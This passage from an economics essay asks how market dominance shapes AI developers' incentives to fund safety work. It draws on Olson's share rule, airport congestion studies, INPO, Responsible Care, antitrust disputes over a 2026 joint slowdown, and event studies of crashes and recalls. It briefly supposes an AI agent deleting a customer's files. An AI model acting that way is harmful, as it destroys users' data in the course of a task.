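A weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe. If the specialist's product must reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety and leave all the safety work to the specialist. Safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the specialist earns almost nothing. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. Tsoy's provider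 negotiates after investing, so it receives part of what it saves its customers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer receives a fixed share of revenue, so it gets nothing for reducing the specialist's costs.

The models also differ on whether bargaining power helps. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests more when it can claim more of the gain. In the simple example from Laufer and colleagues, a larger share for the developer leaves a smaller one for the specialist, and total safety stays at 0.5. A dominant developer that negotiates a larger share might do more of the safety work without making the product safer.

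### How far the parallel with basic research holds

The comparison with Bell Labs fits theory and the more exploratory interpretability research well. Nobody can predict where such work will lead and its results are hard to sell, but a rich parent company can fund it. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research without worrying as much about revenue, much as AT&T's money did at Bell. This freedom depends on the parent company's plans. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relayed a report that Google had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning system for predicting protein structures.

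Nelson's argument from breadth is less useful here, because even a small developer's general-purpose model is used across medicine, law and engineering. A dominant developer's advantage comes mainly from having more users, which makes each improvement and cost saving worth more. That gives it a reason to pay for better training and cheaper monitoring, but much less reason to pay for tests that mainly benefit outsiders.

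## Benefits shared by the whole industry

Some safety work helps every developer, whichever of them pays for it. If one company reports that its agent deleted a customer's files, the others can check their own agents for the same fault. A shared test standard spares each developer from designing its own tests and persuading buyers to believe the results. Developers also share public trust. Many people judge AI as a whole, so one firm's accident can lose its competitors business.

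These are collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group, including members who contribute nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of drivers who each pay extra for a car that pollutes less. Everybody gets cleaner air, so each driver is tempted to save the money and let the others pay. A dominant developer has less to gain from waiting for others, because it makes up most of the group.

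### The share rule

The economist Mancur Olson worked out how much difference this makes in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a firm receives a fixed share, *s*, of whatever the industry gains. It will keep paying for a shared good until

*s* × (the industry's gain from one more unit) = the cost of that unit.

For the industry as a whole, safety work is worth continuing until the gain to all firms from doing more of it equals the cost. A firm with a larger share of the industry continues longer because it captures more of that gain, but any firm with less than the whole industry still stops too soon.

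For example, suppose developers gain 100 × √*g* in total when *g* is spent on incident reporting, and each unit of *g* costs 1. One more unit then adds 50/√*g*. This equals the cost when *g* is 2,500, which is the best level for the industry. A firm with a 60% share receives 30/√*g* and stops spending at 900. A firm with a 20% share receives 10/√*g* and stops at 100.

| Largest firm's share | Total spending | Industry's gain after costs | Percentage of the best possible gain |
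|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 900 | 36% |
| 60% | 900 | 2,100 | 84% |
| 90% | 2,025 | 2,475 | 99% |
| 100% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 100% |

The firm with a 60% share funds only slightly more than a third of the worthwhile reporting, but the industry still gets most of the possible gain because the first units of reporting are the most valuable. Five equal firms do far worse because none of them wants to spend more once their combined spending reaches 100.

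Suppose the leader has 60% of the market and two other firms have 20% each. Neither smaller firm will add to the 900 the leader spends, since each would have spent only 100 on its own. They each gain 600 without spending anything, while the leader, with three times the stake, gains 900 after subtracting what it spent. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

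Forcing the small firms to contribute might not produce any more reporting. If a regulator made each of them pay 200, the leader would cut its own spending from 900 to 500, and the total would stay the same. The cost would be shared more fairly, but reporting would increase only if the small firms had to pay more than 900 between them.

The shortfall depends on how quickly the gains from extra safety work diminish. They diminished faster in the accident-cost example based on Tsoy's model, where a firm with a 60% share would buy about 77% of the amount best for the industry as a whole, compared with 36% here. Both figures leave out benefits to people outside the industry, which would raise the best level of spending.

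The rule also assumes that the leader loses nothing when its rivals gain, which is doubtful for test standards. A little-known developer could use a respected test to convince buyers that its model is as safe as the leader's, so the leader might lose customers by funding the test.

### A test of the rule at airports

Airports are a good place to test the share rule because researchers can observe both each airline's share of flights and the delays. At a busy airport, an extra flight at peak time delays other flights. If 60% of those flights belong to the airline that added it, that airline suffers about 60% of the delay.

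Brueckner, in *The Economics of Airport Congestion*, sets out the reasoning. Let *f*₁ be the number of flights the airline runs and *f*₂ the number its competitors run, and suppose one more flight costs every flight an extra amount *c*′. The airline takes account of the cost to its own flights, *f*₁*c*′, and ignores the cost to the others, *f*₂*c*′. An airport could correct its decision by charging it

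the total delay cost of one more flight × (1 − the airline's share of flights).

An airline with 20% of the flights would pay for 80% of the delay it causes, one with 60% would pay for 40%, and a monopolist would pay nothing. This applies Olson's rule to a harm instead of a benefit. Brueckner admits that charging large airlines less is a "political non-starter".

If the theory is right, an airport with one dominant airline should have shorter delays than an equally busy airport that many airlines share. Brueckner (2002), *Airport congestion when carriers have market power*, found this pattern at the 25 busiest American airports, though it calls its evidence "rudimentary".

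Mayer and Sinai's *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays* (2003) used far more data, covering 66 million flights between 1988 and 2000. For each flight, Mayer and Sinai subtracted the fastest time on the same route that month from the actual travel time, and the difference averaged about 30 minutes. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the airlines' shares of flights, which gives 1 for a single airline and 0.2 for five equal ones. The average airport scored 0.40, close to the 0.44 of the three developers in the example above.

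When concentration was 0.2 higher, travel times were 0.3 to 1.4 minutes shorter. The low estimate comes from following the same airports over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as the number of runways. Even the larger estimates imply that going from average concentration to a single airline would save only about four minutes.

Hubs had a bigger effect. A hub is an airport where an airline's passengers from many cities change planes. Flights leaving a hub took up to 7.2 minutes longer than flights from other airports, and most of the extra delay fell on the hub airline's own flights. Mayer and Sinai argue that the airline accepts the delay in order to offer more connections. If its hub already serves 50 cities, adding another creates 100 new one-way trips to sell, and passengers want to change planes quickly. Long queues at a dominated airport therefore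 don't prove that the airline ignores the delay it causes.

### Why economists disagree about airports

The main challenge to the share rule is that competitors may add flights when the dominant airline holds back. Daniel (1995), in *Congestion Pricing and Capacity of Large Hub Airports*, simulated traffic at Minneapolis–St Paul using a week of real flights. He concluded that if the dominant airline cut its flights at busy times, other airlines would probably fill the gap. The dominant airline would then have given up valuable departure times without shortening the queue.

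If Daniel is right, even a dominant airline needs to be charged for all the delay it causes, including delay to its own flights. Resources for the Future's *Using the Price System to Reduce Airport Congestion* reports that his charges for Minneapolis would average about $1,000 per flight in 2007 dollars, falling to about $360 once airlines had moved flights out of the peak. Brueckner notes that the charges would relieve congestion as much as a 30% increase in the airport's capacity would.

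Daniel and Harback (2008), in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, extended the work to 27 large American airports. They calculated the landing and take-off delay for every minute of operation on peak days, then separated the delay that each aircraft imposed on its own airline from the delay it imposed on others. Their tests largely rejected the hypothesis that airlines internalize the delays they impose on their own flights, since airlines that did so should have spread their flights out more than these airlines did.

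This result depends on the model being right about what the airlines wanted. Daniel assumed that other airlines also prefer the busiest times and so would fill any gaps. But Mayer and Sinai found that the other airlines spread their flights fairly evenly through the day instead of clustering them at the hub airline's peaks. The hub airline might therefore schedule sharp peaks because it values connections highly, not because it disregards delay.

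Daniel and Harback also disputed the evidence on the other side. In *Do Airlines that Dominate Traffic at Hub Airports Experience Less Delay?* (2005), they repeated the tests of Brueckner and of Mayer and Sinai, counting only delay caused by too many flights operating at once. With this narrower measure, the tests rejected internalization.

*Do Carriers Internalize Congestion Costs?* (Rupp 2007; later journal version 2009) showed that the link between airport concentration and delay depends heavily on how delay is measured. In a random sample of about 505,000 flights from 1995 to 2004, more concentrated airports had less delay relative to the fastest possible trip, the benchmark Mayer and Sinai had used, but more delay relative to the timetable.

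The two measures can differ greatly because airlines add time for queues to their timetables. In July 2003, the fastest flight from Boston to New York's LaGuardia took 40 minutes, but airlines scheduled 74 minutes for the 8 a.m. departures. Those flights took about as long as scheduled, so they were roughly on time for passengers but about 34 minutes slower than the fastest flight.

Total extra time is the slack in the timetable plus any lateness. If dominated airports have less extra time and more lateness, their airlines must be scheduling less slack. That would suit an airline that cares more about using its planes and crews efficiently than about passengers arriving late. Rupp cites an estimate that a minute of delay costs about $99, of which about $55 is the value of passengers' time. A dominant airline might therefore take into account its own delay costs but not its passengers'.

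Airlines do pay for some of their delays through lower fares. *Causes and Effects of Air Traffic Delays* (Bilotkach and Lakew, 2019) cites a study of LaGuardia in which an extra minute of delay reduced the average fare by $1.42. The effect was stronger on routes with competition, which suggests that a dominant airline loses less fare revenue when its flights are late.

Newer work has not settled the matter. Ater (2012), in *Internalization of congestion at US hub airports*, found that when the hub airline ran a larger share of the flights, busy periods were longer and delays shorter, as the share rule predicts. Bilotkach and Lakew followed airports from 1993 to 2009 and found more total delay at concentrated ones, but as concentration rose, a smaller share of delay came from causes airlines control. They thought the literature as a whole leaned towards internalization.

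Molnar (2013), in *Congesting the commons*, raises the more worrying possibility that a dominant airline may benefit from congestion. In June 2007, airlines scheduled an average of 62 departures from Newark between 8 and 9 a.m., although no more than 48 ever left in that hour. Continental, the hub airline, accounted for 79% of the scheduled departures. Molnar studied how airlines responded to weather patterns that made queues more likely at certain times of day. They scheduled fewer flights at those times away from their hubs but more at their hubs, apparently because a long queue discourages competitors from entering.

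The airport evidence gives the share rule some support, but the effect is small and depends on what competitors do. For AI, the rule is more believable for an incident database than for a delayed release, because competitors can undo a delay by releasing their own models, while their refusal to pay for a database doesn't undo what the leader has paid for. Molnar's result may also have a parallel in AI, where a dominant developer might prefer safety tests to remain confusing and expensive if that kept smaller companies out.

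### When rivals pay together

Competing firms could also fund a shared good together, without any of them becoming dominant. If the three firms in the worked example spent 2,500 between them, their combined gain after costs would be 400 higher than when the leader paid alone.

The firms would still have trouble agreeing on who should pay. If they split the bill by market share, each small firm would pay 500 and gain 500 after costs, less than the 600 it gets by doing nothing. The leader could offer to pay more, but a small firm might still prefer to leave, because the other two, with 80% of the market, would go on spending 1,600 and the firm that left would receive 800 for free. The agreement therefore needs a way to punish firms that leave or don't do their part.

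American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, grades it from 1 to 5 and shares lessons from incidents at other plants. The chief executives learn each other's grades, so a poor one is embarrassing. It can also raise the plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting them.

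*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes INPO's dealings with Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had complained about the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the owner's board, and early in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. INPO's criticism had more effect once the regulator had acted.

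American reactors became more reliable in the years after INPO's founding, but federal regulation also became stricter, so it's hard to say how much INPO contributed. Unlike AI developers, most utilities were regional monopolies at the time, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by telling one in Georgia about a faulty valve.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had much weaker enforcement. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on matters such as pollution and process safety, but in the early years nobody from outside checked whether they complied, and the programme had no explicit penalties.

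*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. Members also tended to pollute more to begin with, so some may have joined to improve their reputation. Emissions are only one part of safety, and the study doesn't show whether accidents became less common. The trade association that ran the program later began to require outside certification.

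The AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum develops common testing practices, and with several philanthropic donors it created a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities.

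The sharing agreement gives companies a reason to join, because outsiders don't receive the reports. Olson called this a selective incentive, a benefit that a group can keep for its contributing members. But the Forum has nothing like INPO's grades or insurance premiums, so a member faces few consequences if it shares little. In this respect it is closer to early Responsible Care.

### Antitrust law and safety cooperation

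The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing incident reports is fairly easy to defend because each company remains free to compete. An agreement to release models more slowly is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that legal doubt can discourage even the safer kinds of cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation that included only models they had already released. A Lawfare analysis cited by the International Center for Law & Economics suggests that antitrust concerns may limit such work on unreleased models. Testing before release would be more useful, since the developer could still hold the model back. However, a company also has commercial reasons to keep an unfinished model away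 from a competitor.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) last issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity work, meaning cooperation that the agencies would promise not to challenge. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wanted clearer rules on shared standards and safety testing.

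The discussion then turned from testing to slowing development. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that in June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set common standards. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry jointly slow its development of advanced AI. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Three days later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three companies were already working together.

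On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They object to what they call "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own for safety.

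The share rule suggests that slowing down alone won't achieve much. A company that does so bears the full cost, receives only part of the benefit and may lose customers to competitors. The plaintiffs' own evidence includes a July statement by AI company employees about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But the plaintiffs have reason to be suspicious of a joint slowdown, because it could reduce the companies' spending and protect them from competition even if it did nothing for safety. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the companies were motivated by safety or by these commercial benefits.

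American officials shared this suspicion. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had approached Congress and regulators about an exemption that was broader than Amodei's narrow waiver and would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure the safety talks instead.

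The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most shared safety work. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, firms that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit their liability to actual damages, rather than the usual triple damages, if they lose an antitrust case. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or receive special protection. One of the answers they could choose was that no exemption is needed because existing antitrust principles can already recognize genuine safety cooperation.

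Permission would not guarantee a slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists other obstacles, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump.

A dominant developer has a legal advantage in delaying a launch, because the ban on agreements doesn't cover a company's own decision about when to release its model. A developer with 60% of the market could delay on its own, while three developers with 20% each could be sued for agreeing to do so. The advantage is much smaller for incident reporting, because competitors can probably share reports legally. In the worked example, the firms would together pay for 2,500 units of reporting under a binding agreement, while the dominant firm would pay for only 900 without one.

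## Reputation and the spread of losses after an accident

After an accident, some customers switch from the company at fault to a competitor. Others stop trusting the product, whoever makes it, and regulators may tighten the rules for the whole industry. A competitor gains from the first reaction and loses from the other two, so its incentive to help prevent other firms' accidents depends on whether the gain or the losses are larger.

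The three developers in the incident-reporting example have 60%, 20% and 20% of a market worth $100 million a year. Suppose a firm that has an accident loses 10% of its sales to its rivals, who gain in proportion to their size. Every firm, including the one at fault, also loses 5% of its sales because of distrust. The table gives the change in each firm's sales, in millions of dollars.

| | Leader has the accident | A small firm has the accident |
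|---|---|---|
| Leader | −9 | −1.5 |
| Small firm at fault | | −3 |
| Each small firm not at fault | +2 | −0.5 |
| Whole industry | −5 | −5 |

When the leader has the accident, each small firm gains $3 million from switching and loses $1 million to distrust, so neither has a commercial reason to help the leader avoid it. When a small firm has the accident, the leader loses $3 million to distrust because it has many customers of its own, and regains only half of that from switching because the small firm has few. The leader would therefore pay something to make its small rivals safer, though less than the share rule suggests. If distrust cost each firm less than 2.5% of its sales, the leader would gain from a small rival's accident.

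The leader also has a strong reason to prevent its own accidents. It loses $9 million when the industry loses only $5 million, because $6 million of its loss goes to rivals. If it bought both rivals, dissatisfied customers would have nowhere else to go, and an accident would cost it only the $5 million. A larger share therefore strengthens the incentive only up to a point. (In practice the change would be gradual, since a tiny rival could not take on many new customers.)

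### Air crashes

Economists often measure such losses with an event study. They use share prices from before an accident to work out how a company's shares usually move with the stock market. The abnormal return is the part of the later movement that this relationship doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × the market's return),

where *a* and *b* come from the earlier prices. If investors judge the news well, the abnormal return shows how much the accident changed the company's expected future profit.

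Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash, but they cannot insure against losing passengers. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, looked for that loss in share prices and passenger numbers. Rose (1991) reports their figures in *Fear of Flying?*, a review of research on airline safety. The 1988 study covered 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. After the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days. The two-day fall was worth about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

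Borenstein and Zimmerman called the loss "quite small relative to the total social cost". Even at $1 million per life, a very low figure, $12 million equals the value of only 12 lives.

Passenger numbers hardly responded to accidents before 1978, when the government still regulated fares and routes. After 13 later accidents, airlines lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. That estimate is only marginally significant, and it is hard to reconcile with the share prices. It implies that the average airline lost more than $100 million in revenue, but its market value fell by much less, and Rose doubted that savings from carrying fewer passengers could explain the difference.

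Share prices may also exaggerate the damage. *Sentiment and stock prices* reports that the whole stock market lost an average of more than $60 billion after an aviation disaster, although the actual economic loss was at most $1 billion. Prices recovered within two days. An event study subtracts the market's overall movement, but frightened investors may sell airline shares more heavily than others. A study covering only two days would count that extra fall as lost profit.

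Rival airlines seemed to gain little. After the eight deadliest crashes, demand for other airlines may have risen by 1% for a month, but their share prices did not respond. But an average near zero can include gains and losses that cancel out. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) separated the two by measuring how much each rival's markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. Close competitors should gain most from passengers switching airlines, while distrust of flying should hurt distant competitors too. They found evidence of both effects in data from 1978 to 1996.

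Reputation may keep airlines safe even if the penalty after a crash is small. As Rose points out, passengers who already expect rare accidents learn little from one more. They might still desert an airline they caught neglecting maintenance, and fear of that could be enough to keep every airline careful. But the penalty would also be small if passengers ignored safety records, and event studies cannot show which explanation is correct.

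Investors may distinguish accidents by their cause. Rose describes a study by Mitchell and Maloney in which airlines' shares fell by about 2.3% over two days after 34 crashes that involved pilot error. After 22 crashes that were not the airline's fault, the estimated fall was about half as large, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish a difference. Higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of the loss after pilot error, so customers' reactions accounted for only part of it.

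### When regulators respond

In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. The shares of its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10% in four days, and by another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every DC-10. The announcement of the grounding also lowered American's shares by 5.3% and those of other airlines with DC-10s by 2.9%, but did not affect the shares of airlines without them.

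Another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. In a sample of 14 routes, a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it during the next two weeks. Most of this effect disappeared within eight weeks, and McDonnell Douglas's shares moved with the market. Rose therefore suspects that the losses in 1979 had more to do with the FAA than with the plane's reputation. But Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and argued that regulation and lawsuits did not explain all of the loss. The 1979 crash may have raised that average, since Chalk's data show no significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed.

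Nuclear power shows more clearly how regulation spreads the cost of an accident. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, describe how regulators tightened safety rules and delayed the certification of new reactors after the partial meltdown there in March 1979. Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents*, summarizes their results for 83 electric utilities. The average utility lost 4% of its share value within five weeks. Utilities that got at least 20% of their capacity from nuclear power lost 6.6%, and those with reactors from the company that built Three Mile Island lost 6.9%.

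By contrast, Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, followed weekly returns for more than a year and found little effect on other utilities, whether or not they owned reactors. The abnormal returns of General Public Utilities, which owned the plant, added up to −122% after 52 weeks. (A sum of weekly returns can fall below −100%.) Even this loss was not statistically significant once Chen and colleagues allowed for a change in how closely the shares followed the market.

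Yet the company cut its dividend and warned of bankruptcy, and four years later the estimated cost of the clean-up was $975 million. A test that cannot confirm a loss of that size could easily miss a 5% fall at other utilities, so Chen and colleagues' result is weak evidence against a spillover.

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is a cleaner test, because American utilities had not caused it and could not win customers from the Soviet plant. Almost all their reactors also used a different design. Aktar nevertheless found that the shares of 99 American utilities fell by an average of 2.1% in about three days, a total loss of more than $7 billion. The loss depended on how exposed each company was to nuclear regulation:

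| American utilities | Abnormal return after Chernobyl |
|---|---|
| No nuclear capacity | −0.2% (not significant) |
| Nuclear share below 20% | −1.6% |
| Nuclear share above 40% | −2.6% |
| Nuclear plants under construction | −4.5% |
| Existing regulatory trouble over nuclear plants | −5.6% |

The last two groups overlap with the others. Investors seem to have worried more about what regulators would do than about a similar accident in the United States. If they had mainly feared an accident, utilities with reactors near large populations should have lost more. They did not after Chernobyl, although there was weak evidence of this after Three Mile Island.

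An AI developer with most of the industry's business would probably bear most of the losses from a backlash after an accident, even if a small competitor caused the accident. That gives a dominant developer a reason to share safety methods with its rivals. The reason is weaker if the backlash leads to rules that impose fixed costs, such as an expensive test for every model, because those costs weigh more heavily on small firms. Companies' losses also differ from society's, since stricter rules may prevent later accidents.

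### Toys and German cars

Distrust did far more damage in the American toy industry. In 2007 the Consumer Product Safety Commission recalled large numbers of toys, mostly for containing too much lead. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, counted 212 recalls of toys and other children's products that year and found large losses at manufacturers that had recalled nothing. In an earlier version (2009), they put those manufacturers' Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys about 25% below their 2005 level.

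The comparison with 2005 is rough because toys go in and out of fashion. A weak economy is an unlikely explanation, since book sales were flat between 2006 and 2007 and video-game sales rose 43%. Share prices also suggest a general loss of confidence. From late May to the end of 2007, shares fell 25.6% at toy makers with recalls and 7.6% at those without, with no similar break in the wider market. Most of the decline came gradually instead of on the days of recalls, so a standard event study would have missed much of it.

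A recall could hurt a rival with a similar product and help one with a different product. Sales of Thomas the Tank Engine vehicles made by RC2, which had recalled some of them, fell by 58.5%. Sales of Thomas vehicles from other companies fell by 42.9%, perhaps because parents could not tell them apart. When Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures, its sales of Dora figures and playsets fell by 53%, but rivals sold over 40% more of other kinds of Dora toys.

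Mattel's total Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys fell by 17%, less than the industry's decline of roughly 25%, even though several of the year's most prominent recalls were of its toys. Freedman and colleagues suggest that large, diversified manufacturers could promote products that had not been recalled, and that many parents may not have known that Mattel owned Fisher-Price. A large firm may therefore escape some of the penalty for its own mistakes while small firms suffer for them.

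Recalls that attracted more than 100 news stories reduced sales in the affected product category by about a third, while those with fewer than ten had no detectable effect. The recalls with the most coverage were all Mattel's, so the effect of publicity cannot be separated from that of the company. But if the press pays more attention to a market leader, the leader has more reason both to avoid accidents and to hide them.

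Freedman and colleagues conclude that toy makers invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, because each ignores what its recalls cost the others. They think common standards would help, especially when the danger comes from a practice that many firms share, as it did for toy makers, almost all of whom manufactured in China.

A scandal at one company can reduce trust in only some of its competitors, as Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows. In 2015 the company admitted using software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal reduced what buyers would pay for cars from other German manufacturers by an average of $2,057 and cut those manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6%. Volkswagen evidently shared part of its reputation with other German carmakers. A carmaker's market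 share would therefore have been a poor guide to its share of the collective loss.

The fraud also harmed people who had never bought a Volkswagen, because they breathed the extra pollution. Car buyers can therefore punish an industry for harm to third parties, although they may have cared more that Volkswagen had deceived its customers.

### What AI incidents have cost developers

There is very little comparable evidence for AI. *RealHarm* (2025) collects failures in products that use language models. In almost 90% of cases, it classifies damage to reputation as the main harm to the business using the model. The cases come from public reports, which are more likely to cover embarrassing failures than quiet ones. The collection does not estimate how many customers the businesses lost.

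Its largest financial example is from 2023, when a factual error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The error injured nobody. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind its competitors, so the episode is better evidence of the value of a capable model than of a safe one.

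Larger collections of incidents record how people responded, but not how much business the developer lost. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyses 962 incidents, from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams, for patterns in how developers, users and lawmakers reacted. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks the companies involved had described to investors. The filings covered system failures far more often than harms to society, and companies tended to update them to reflect incidents only when someone could hold the company to account.

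That pattern fits the idea that developers notice harm mainly when it threatens them. It does not show what the incidents cost, because a company might omit a harm that cost it nothing or one that cost it money. *Whose Risks Count?* proposes future research linking incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices. Even then, share prices may reveal little about AI at a company like Alphabet, which earns money from many other businesses.

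How far an AI accident would lead customers to switch developers rather than distrust them all is, for now, a matter of judgement. If an agent deletes a customer's files because its developer skipped an obvious test, other customers can move to a more careful developer. If the cause is a training method that every developer uses, customers have good reason to distrust all of them, as parents did with toys. A dominant developer has the most to gain from preventing this second kind of accident at other companies.

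## Market power and the reward for a safer product

A developer can also profit from safety when no accident has happened, because customers will pay more for a model they expect to cause them less trouble. A firm whose customers have few alternatives can raise its price more easily, which might make safety especially profitable. But it can also keep them while offering less safety than they want.

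### Whose wishes set the level of safety

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1975 that a monopolist may choose the wrong quality because the price it can charge doesn't reflect how much most customers value quality. A firm that charges everyone the same price has to keep it low enough for the marginal customer, who would stop buying if it rose any further. An improvement therefore earns the firm only what the marginal customer would pay for it, times the number of customers, while its total value depends on what the average customer would pay.

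In this invented example, a monopolist sells a model to three businesses at a single yearly price. The model costs nothing to run, and the monopolist can add either of two safety features for $5,000 per customer. All figures are in thousands of dollars.

| | Hospital | Law firm | Children's games company | Total value | Total cost | Change in developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 100 | 80 | 60 | 240 | 0 | |
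| Check for factual errors | +20 | +10 | +2 | 32 | 15 | −9 |
| Stricter language filter | +1 | +1 | +12 | 14 | 15 | +21 |

The developer profits most by charging $60,000 and selling to all three customers. The factual check lets it raise the price by only $2,000, so it leaves the check out, even though the check is worth twice its cost. The language filter lets it charge $12,000 more, so it adds the filter, even though the filter is worth slightly less than it costs. Safety can therefore be too low or too high, depending on whether marginal customers care about it less or more than the average customer.

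The problem is smaller if the developer negotiates a separate price with each business, because it can then charge the hospital for the factual check. Competition can also help, because a hospital choosing between two similar models is a marginal customer of both developers, however much it values having a model at all. Under a monopoly, the marginal customers are the ones closest to doing without AI, and they may have the least at stake.

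In *Product safety, contracts, and liability*, Hua and Spier (2020) apply similar reasoning to a firm whose customers differ in how often they have accidents. If the accident-prone customers gain the least from the product overall, the firm accepts liability in its contracts and invests efficiently in safety, but if they gain the most, it disclaims liability and invests too little. The hospital may fit the second case, since it could gain a lot from a good model and lose a lot from a bad answer.

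### Safety paid for in advance

When customers all face the same risk and can see how safe a product is, market power may make no difference to safety. Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, call this the traditional result. Cutting the expected harm from each unit by $1 lets a firm charge $1 more for it, whether the firm is a monopolist or one of many. A monopolist sells fewer units than competing firms would, but they are just as safe.

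The traditional result assumes that safety adds a cost to each unit sold. But much of the cost of making an AI model safe comes before the first sale and is the same for a thousand customers as for a million. Daughety and Reinganum also describe a model for this case, in which firms first invest in safety and then decide how much to sell. The reward for extra safety is the saving on each unit times the number of units sold, so it is larger for firms that sell more. A firm with rivals gets a further reward, because its safer product leads them to sell less.

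The table applies their formulas to firms that sell identical products and start at the same level of safety. The last column compares each firm's reward with the combined benefit to customers and sellers.

| Number of sellers | Each seller's reward, relative to a monopolist's | Reward as a share of the total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 67% |
| 2 | 89% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 120% |

The monopolist gets the largest reward but captures only two thirds of the benefit. The rest goes to customers, because a monopolist with lower costs profits by selling more on better terms. Three sellers invest more than is best for the market, for the same reason that Tsoy's travel agencies do.

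The monopolist's product is therefore safer than any of the three competitors' products, but less safe than it should be. The best level of safety is lower with three sellers because each pays for its own safety work and spreads the cost over fewer sales. These results depend on customers being able to observe safety, and they leave out harm to third parties.

### Profit as a bond

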